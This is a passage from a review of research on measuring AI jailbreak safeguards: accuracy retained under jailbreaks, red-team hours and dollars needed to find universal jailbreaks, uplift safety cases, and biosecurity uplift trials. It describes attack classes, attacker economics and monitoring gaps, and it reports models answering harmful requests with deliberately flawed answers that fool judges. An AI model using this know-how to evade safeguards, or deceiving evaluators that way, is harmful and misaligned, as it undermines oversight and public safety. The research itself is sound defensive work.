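More recent models seem to lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked the company's safeguards. Nineteen encode the request, so the model has to decode it before answering, and some also disguise the answer. The other nine use techniques such as role-play.

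The five tests were multiple-choice and covered graduate-level science, biosecurity knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting the answer directly or asking for an explanation first. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they reported results for the way of asking that gave the highest accuracy, and did the same for the baseline. They tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at maximum thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering.

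Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 64.6 → 39.1 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
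| Biosecurity | 82.2 → 55.1 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 → 32.7 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| Protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

For uplift, the accuracy that remains matters more than the percentage lost. When jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On the cloning test, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 25% of its accuracy, compared with 17% for Opus 4.5, but it still answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 63%, so it would have helped an attacker more despite its higher tax.

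The cloning test also accounts for about two thirds of the remaining loss in the strongest model, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. On the other four tests, that model lost an average of only 3.5%. The baseline scores on the cloning test are all consistent with a set of 33 questions, so each question would be worth three percentage points.

Stronger models probably lose less performance when jailbroken mainly because they are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined science-test transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how well a model decoded the questions and how accurately it answered them. Opus 4.5 could read some encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that rely on role-play or planted instructions reduced performance by less than 10% in Sonnet 4 and stronger models, while the loss from encoded jailbreaks fell more gradually as models improved.

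Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they reduce accuracy, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) reports an earlier result in which some jailbreaks cut accuracy on the same science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A developer might therefore hope that better filters would force attackers to use elaborate jailbreaks that make the answers much less accurate.

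The study gives little support to that hope. The strongest attack got past Anthropic's filters on at least 92% of 25 harmful test prompts and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking, by only 2%. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past the filters, so the average accuracy loss of 7.7% mainly reflects attacks that no longer work against those filters. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse.

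As the jailbreak tax shrinks, the success rate becomes a better way to compare attacks on a single model. If no jailbreak reduces accuracy much, the one that gets more answers will usually get more correct answers. The success rate remains a poor way to compare models. Even if jailbreaks had the same success rate on both models, 73% of the answers to the cloning questions would be correct from Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, compared with 40% from Haiku 4.5.

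### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks tended to do more damage on tests that require reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it reasoned first. The losses below are calculated from their accuracies, and the averages treat Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking as a sixth model:

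| Test | Gain from reasoning, in points | Average loss, all models | Loss, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.1 | 12% | 2% |
| Protocols | 6.8 | 12% | 0% |
| Virology | 7.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Cloning | 17.2 | 25% | 25% |
| Science | 24.7 | 22% | 6% |

The pattern is suggestive at best. Reasoning helps about equally on protocols and virology, but the losses on virology were much larger. Zhu and colleagues also warn that five tests are too few for a firm conclusion and that the tests differ in other ways, such as question length. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that the jailbreak tax was no higher on harder maths, because even school maths problems take several steps.

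If jailbreaks impair reasoning, they should lower scores more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested nine of the jailbreaks on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, using 30 open-ended biology tasks in which the model used tools and delegated work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, which would bring it down to about 35%, but the reductions from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model's scores had fallen by 8–15% on the multiple-choice tests.

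Small errors can add up in this way. If a jailbreak made a model 5% less likely to get each step right, its chance of completing a task that required ten independent correct steps would fall by 40%. The match with the measured loss is a coincidence. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it.

Zhu and colleagues call the agent results preliminary. They had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions, and a better adaptation might preserve more of the model's ability. But the agent often stopped disguising its work partway through a task, which a monitoring system would have detected, and an agent that kept up the disguise might have done worse. For now, a bypass seems weaker evidence of useful help on a long task than on a single question.

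### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was about as high on the larger models. Zhu and colleagues found that it fell steeply as models became more capable. No experiment has isolated the cause of this difference, so the explanations below are inferences from the two studies' methods.

The strongest model in one study was about as capable as the weakest in the other, at least by baseline accuracy on biosecurity questions from the same collection. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% and Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2%. If a model's losses start to fall only once it can easily decode a disguised request, the models in the 2025 study may have been just short of that point.

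The types of attack also differed. The largest losses in accuracy in 2025 came from attacks in which another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrote the request. If the rewriting model leaves out a number or changes the problem, even a perfect target model will answer wrongly. Nikolić and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to change only the text around the question, but it may not always have done so. An encoded request still contains every word of the original, so whether the target model loses accuracy depends on whether it can decode the request, which stronger models do better.

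None of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study uses a language model to rewrite the request, so the study can't show that stronger models would maintain answer quality under the attacks that reduced it most in 2025. The target model may matter for those attacks too. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%, far below the largest on Llama 3.1 70B, although the two models were made to refuse in different ways.

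Choosing the best of ten ways to ask also favours strong models. For Haiku 4.5, requesting the answer directly most often worked best. The Opus models benefited more from longer instructions that took them through the problem in stages. The 2025 study instead prescribed one answer format for each type of question. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using a single way of asking throughout would lower accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks.

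Attackers might not be able to pick the best way of asking as well as Zhu and colleagues did, because attackers who need the information don't have the correct answers to compare results against. They could practise on harmless questions first, but the best way of asking varied between jailbreaks, tests and models. The reported losses are probably closer to what a well-prepared attacker would face than to what a casual one would.

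The two studies also treat refusals differently. Nikolić and colleagues exclude them when calculating the tax, while Zhu and colleagues count them as errors when calculating accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' scoring can only make the 2026 losses look larger, so it doesn't explain why they are smaller. A direct test would be to run the 2025 rewriting attacks on recent models.

### From test questions to harmful requests

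Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure accuracy but leave out much of what an attacker needs. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than writing a complete procedure. In some of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the model reasoned about a disguised question and then received the possible answers in plain text. An attacker who didn't know the answer couldn't provide those options.

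Guessing also makes the loss of accuracy from jailbreaks look smaller. Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, but it could expect to get 25% of them right by chance. Subtracting that 25% from both scores raises the loss to 47%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%, so the difference between strong and weak models remains.

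*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examined full written answers. Its judge splits an answer into steps, checks each one with a web search, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. On three of four public test sets, it rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled responses that had previously counted as successes.

Step order matters because most multi-step answers in such test sets are procedures. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of 137 harmless how-to guides so that the procedures would no longer work. The StrongREJECT rubric then rejected only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order, while the new judge rejected 61% of those it had accepted.

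These rejections don't measure the jailbreak tax, because Wu and colleagues had no answers from the same model without a jailbreak. An ordinary model may give a bad procedure because it lacks the knowledge for a better one. The judge may also reject correct steps if it can't find support for them online, which could be a particular problem with dangerous technical information.

Tests that use harmless questions could also miss errors that models make only when a request is harmful. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it useless. More capable models did this more convincingly, and the answers fooled every tested judge that looked only at the output. Wu and colleagues' judge still accepted 42% of 154 such responses, and the StrongREJECT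 rubric accepted 96%. However, nobody had checked that each response was actually wrong.

A model that behaves this way could keep nearly all its accuracy on harmless questions under a jailbreak and still give an attacker bad answers. Nikolić and colleagues' criminal maths problems might reveal some of this, since they look harmful to the model, but they wouldn't show whether the errors were deliberate or due to ordinary confusion. Developers can't count on the behaviour as a safeguard, because it varies unpredictably even between models in the same family.

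The trend towards smaller losses also comes from a single family of models, tested by their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic has little obvious reason to exaggerate this result, because it makes the models look more dangerous when jailbroken. But outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because Zhu and colleagues withheld the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse. They expect the trend to hold for other developers' models and call for tests of this. No such tests appeared to have been published by December 2026.

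The best open-weight models had probably overtaken Opus 4.6 by then, so an attacker who can run one of them with its refusals removed may gain nothing from jailbreaking Opus 4.6, even if the jailbreak barely reduces accuracy.

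## Expert red-teaming that measures an attacker's effort

Some testers measure how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards, rather than how many requests succeed. Experienced red-teamers search for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and record the hours or dollars they spend finding it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, in contrast to getting a model to say something toxic once. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewording any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards.

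People don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for many of the leading developers, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Two leading systems released six months apart took very different amounts of work to break. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. The first had a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may come from different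 developers.

AISI reports that the answers its universal jailbreaks extract are about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. But it claims only a high rate of compliance for the comparison between 10 minutes and 7 hours. It warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because a compliant answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on the type of request. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful requests, according to Davies. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

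Some of these differences could be luck. Suppose a red-teamer has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. If the testers search once per model, the times for two equally protected models will differ at least 40-fold about 5% of the time and at least tenfold about 18% of the time. The 40-fold gap is probably real, especially because the faster result came from a known weakness. A tenfold gap between two developers is weaker evidence unless the testers repeat the search.

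AISI attributes the improvement to developers' investment in defences, not to models becoming more capable. It compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and found an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.3. Davies describes a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better. The comparison used attack success rates, so it doesn't show how capability relates to expert hours. But it suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability to protect a model, even though a more capable model's answers would help an attacker more.

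*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In 2025, Davies gave a time of 10 minutes for requests outside biology, so developers may since have extended their strongest protections to hacking. But the two figures come from different models and possibly different kinds of request.

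### Dollars to a universal jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money. In July 2026, it tested four flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and continued only if it worked on at least half of them. A jailbreak counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests there.

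A language model graded each response from 0 to 1 on three criteria. To count as a success, the response needed at least 0.75 for complying with the request, 0.75 for relevance, and 0.5 for containing the harmful details on a list written for that request. This is stricter than checking for a refusal, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly assess accuracy or uplift. They drew up the lists from another language model's answers, so a response could repeat that model's mistakes and still score well.

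They estimated what an attacker with their tools would pay, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
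| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Leaving aside an adjustment for jailbreaks that are nearly the same, the calculation is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per jailbreak tested × jailbreaks tested

The imagined attacker tries each jailbreak on 8 of 103 requests, then tests the promising ones on the other 95. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of jailbreaks pass the first test, and one in 100 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per jailbreak and tests about 100 jailbreaks to find a universal one, for a total of about $88.

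The dollar figures depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in the cyber domain, where the table has $206. The lower figure appears to come from dividing the money spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found. The ranking of the models is more stable, and it held under every change Timm and colleagues made to the settings. The estimated cost of a jailbreak also depends on what the developer charges for using the model, so halving that price would halve the estimate without weakening any safeguard.

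Expertise makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the jailbreaks the red-teamer assembled were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would need to test only one or two jailbreaks on Grok and about two on Gemini, so estimates based on random search are far too high for such a person.

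The ">$14,200" entries mean that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. If 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks all fail, up to three in 1,000 of that kind could still work, at 95% confidence, and finding one at about that rate would cost an estimated $14,200. Other kinds of attack could cost less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against such systems.

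The biology result for the newer models is also less reassuring than it looks, because the automated grading could have hidden jailbreaks that worked. When FAR.AI's own red-teamers checked 600 responses, they found that the grading had counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, because ten passed the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

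Effort figures can go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 no longer worked well by July, when a new filter blocked it in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later. For newer models, the available figures are mostly success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds on requests about chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and about 51% of the time against Astra, though a single success wouldn't necessarily be a universal jailbreak.

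### Grading against a helpful-only model

Even with a universal jailbreak, a model may give worse answers than it could without safeguards. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues grade each answer against one from a helpful-only version of the same model. Scores range from 0 for an answer that is no help to 1 for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's. Red-teamers can combine material from several conversations and submit it as their answer.

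The result depends partly on what the red-teamers know. Attackers usually don't have the correct answer and lose time if they follow a wrong one, so the most realistic test withholds the answers and penalises wrong submissions. Clymer and colleagues instead let red-teamers submit as often as every five minutes and tell them their score each time. This makes the task easier than a real attacker's, which gives a more cautious estimate of the safeguards' strength.

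A grade of 1 means that the jailbreak restored all the help the model could give, which may not be much, so developers also have to test what the helpful-only model can do. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, include both measurements. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, then separately reports internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. In the September card for the next versions, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also separates capability from safeguards in its products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations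 in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable 5's safeguards also show why counting answers isn't enough. When its filters detect a hacking request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. As a result, Anthropic finds that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker who fails to get past the filters may still get a helpful answer from Opus 4.8, so the safeguard's benefit is the difference in capability between the two models.

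### From effort to estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues try to turn red-team effort into an estimate of harm in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A hypothetical developer argues that the expected yearly harm from novices using its model stays below a chosen threshold. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

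Experts first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer plots how many requests each person gets answered against the time they spend evading safeguards. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them and adds time to their score instead. The added time is based on how long a second red team takes to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

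An "uplift model" compares the risk with and without the AI system. In each situation,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is the average chance of success across attackers who persist for different lengths of time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. The inputs are:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| a: attempts per year | Expert estimate |
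| D: damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| f(t): how long attackers persist | Expert estimate |
| p(t) with no model: chance of success after time t | Expert estimate |
| p(t) with the helpful-only model | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
| Q: requests per day to the helpful-only model | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
| E(r): time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red-team results |

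Red-teaming supplies only the last input. If experts overestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the estimated uplift is ten times too high, however carefully the developer tests its safeguards. Human trials can improve the estimates of how likely people are to succeed with and without the model, but they can't show how many people will try.

To calculate the effect of safeguards, Clymer and colleagues assume that they only slow attackers down:

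p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q)

After making r requests, an attacker is as likely to succeed as with the helpful-only model, but reaches that point E(r) later.

Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, of whom 80 give up after 4 weeks and 20 after 24 weeks. With the helpful-only model, the chance of success is 0.2% after 2 weeks, 1% after 4, 4% after 12 and 10% after 24. One kind of safeguard costs the attacker a single working day, spent finding a universal jailbreak. Another doubles the time needed for every request. With these invented figures:

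| Situation | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 24 weeks | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 | |
| Helpful-only model | 1% | 10% | 2.80 | 2.52 |
| One day lost in total | 0.92% | 9.9% | 2.72 | 2.44 |
| Time doubled for every request | 0.2% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours that AISI measured would do little to reduce harm if a real attacker were prepared to work for weeks, could match the experts' speed, and could keep using the jailbreak. It would matter much more if novices needed months, or if the developer soon found and blocked the jailbreak.

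When safeguards are very strong, the equation can wrongly produce a negative uplift. It assumes that attackers keep making the same requests in the same order, even if they spend all their time trying to get past the safeguards, so their estimated chance of success could fall below what it would be with no model. Real attackers could give up on the model and use other sources, so a cautious developer should never set the chance of success below the no-model figure.

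Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. Besides the fixed sequence of requests, they assume that an attempt takes at least two weeks, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of these are false but think a developer can make all of them cautious. They call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

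Under the safety case, the developer keeps paying red-teamers to look for jailbreaks after release, and commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold because attempts at misuse were slow. The safety case is much harder to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which could include some cyberattacks.

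### Experts, novices and shared jailbreaks

A measure of effort counts failed attempts, so testers can't make a jailbreak look better by running it hundreds of times, as they can with ASR. If they also grade answers against a helpful-only model's, the measure includes much of the jailbreak tax. But a new problem is that the testers aren't the attackers.

Experts are probably faster than most attackers. UK AI Security Institute researchers expect a novice to take far longer than the 7 hours their own red-teamer needed. But paid testers may get bored, or go easy on a company in which they own shares. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying a bonus for success and hiring people with no stake in the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests giving red-teamers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weakened versions of them,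 because a determined attacker might put in more effort.

A large group of novices may find a jailbreak quickly even if each novice is slow. Suppose novices take an average of 700 hours to find a universal jailbreak, 100 times as long as an expert. If 100 of them search independently, with a constant chance of success per hour, the first will find one after an average of seven hours. If that person posts it online, the other 99 need only copy it. The 10-minute result in AISI's comparison shows how much time a public weakness can save attackers.

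Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem. They let red-teamers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and propose that the developer buy any jailbreak on sale for less than a novice might pay. The developer would also retrain its filters daily on newly discovered jailbreaks. These measures work best against jailbreaks that people share openly, but a small group could keep one private and use it sparingly enough to avoid detection.

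Money is also less of a barrier than it might seem from the leaderboard's largest figures. A novice with nearly $30,000 could afford a $14,200 search, and a criminal group or a government could spend far more. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that it expected attackers to be motivated to bypass its safeguards because help from such a capable model is valuable to them.

The hours needed to break safeguards are also hard to compare over time because attackers improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. The same safeguards might take fewer hours to break a year later, and automation can replace hours of expert work with computing costs. To measure progress fairly, testers would have to attack old and new safeguards with the same people and tools.

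Effort could still be a better surrogate than ASR for comparing safeguards on a single model, because the underlying capability stays the same. Between models, the same effort can correspond to very different uplift. Google DeepMind's paper says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A direct test would measure both red-team effort and human uplift across a range of models and safeguards, but none appeared to have been published by December 2026.

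## Human trials on written and computer-based tasks

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, not how often the model answers or how long its safeguards hold. Researchers give the same task to two groups, called arms. Only one arm may use the model, and the difference between the two arms' results is the uplift. The tasks stand in for real attacks and include answering hard biology questions, writing plans for experts to grade, and breaking into computer networks built for the purpose.

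### Designing the comparison

Participants in the control arm, who work without the model, can usually use the internet. Search engines now add AI summaries to their results, so in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had control participants use a search setting that omits them. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, an internet-only control measures what AI as a whole adds, not what one more model adds.

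Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding an arm in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

Grading is easy when the questions have known answers or the task has a clear outcome, such as whether a participant gets into a network. Plans need expert graders, who shouldn't know which arm of the trial each plan came from. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which staff removed phrases like "the LLM told me" before the experts saw the plans.

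Researchers also have to choose which version of the model to test. A trial of the public version measures the uplift that remains despite the safeguards, for people about as good as the participants at getting around them. A trial of a helpful-only version, which participants don't need to jailbreak, measures the uplift that the safeguards have to prevent.

### Trials of written plans

In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared teams that planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The trial had 15 teams, with four to six in each condition, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI's trial that year had 100 participants, half experts and half students, in groups of 25. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that people with GPT-4 scored about 15% higher than those without it, a difference that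 was not statistically significant.

Neither result was strong evidence of safety. A comparison of five teams with five others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two standard deviations, which means the average assisted team does better than about 98% of unassisted ones. With 25 people in each group, the difference still has to be about 0.8 standard deviations.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 were also small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The assisted groups used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Only the Opus 4 result was statistically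 significant. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported another trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail:

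| Arm | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written, and the uplift measured by working protocols was zero. Someone with fewer errors left to fix may be closer to success, but the rubric score is then another surrogate for real-world uplift, as jailbreak success is.

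Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. This could be due to chance, or to having three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours. Anthropic labels only the Mythos Preview arms as helpful-only, so differences between Mythos Preview and the Opus models may also reflect a difference in safeguards.

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, was far larger, with 527 participants who had little or no relevant training. They planned attacks in one of four domains. One group used a search engine and another used a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime graded each plan.

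Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if the improvement is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They also had experts rate the quality of the model's instruction:

| Domain | Conversations rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
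| Biological | 19% | No |

The model's instruction was about equally good in the chemical and radiological domains, but it made a material difference only to the radiological plans. So even expert ratings of a model's answers could be a poor guide to uplift. One possible reason for the difference is that people could find more of the chemical information without the model. The strict rule for what counts as material also matters, because the model did improve the operational side of existing chemical plans, but not enough to meet that rule.

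Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Such a retest is a more direct test of a safeguard than counting refusals. It would also have supplied one data point for a trial-level association if there were an attack success rate (ASR) for the model before and after these changes. But Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the retest.

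In these trials, experts judged plans that nobody carried out. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those using only the internet. Carrying out a protocol also takes hands-on work, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tests in a laboratory.

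### Novices with a choice of models

Zhang and colleagues, who are mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices long tasks and several models to choose from. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

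The eight task sets ranged from multiple-choice questions with a limit of 1.5 hours each to a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours. The assisted participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others.

People with AI did better than controls on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be an odds ratio, because adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high.

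On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

The models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, novices with model assistance scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. An attacker who copied the model's answers would have outscored the average participant, so a trial with inexperienced users can understate how much help a model offers.

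The participants also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When assisted novices were completely confident, their average score was only about 45%. The experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic noticed that it seemed to help most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that people may miss errors outside their own field.

AI made no significant difference on the long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%. All participants had received the research paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the exercise a test of reading rather than of searching for information, which left less for AI to add. If so, giving participants the paper removed the uplift without any change to the models or their safeguards.

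### Whether safeguards got in the way

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses) despite safeguards. At face value, this suggests that most novices could get past the safeguards of 2025 without special skill. It would also mean that a low ASR on a standard set of jailbreaks is a poor guide to what ordinary users can get.

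But participants were not asked about safeguards. After each task they wrote a free-form note, and one of the prompts was to describe when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then marked the notes that mentioned a struggle with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6% is the share it did not mark, so it includes anyone who struggled but didn't write about it.

That part of the analysis may also count people once for each task set they worked on, since all its percentages fit counts out of 77 and the study had only 57 participants. A separate code for refusals by a language model applied to 24.7% of the assisted group and 22.1% of the control group. The control group wasn't allowed to use language models, so that code can't be a reliable record of refusals.

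Even a better survey wouldn't give a jailbreak success rate, because many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory biology. A model may answer those without a jailbreak, as GLM-5.2 did with CAISI's exploit tasks.

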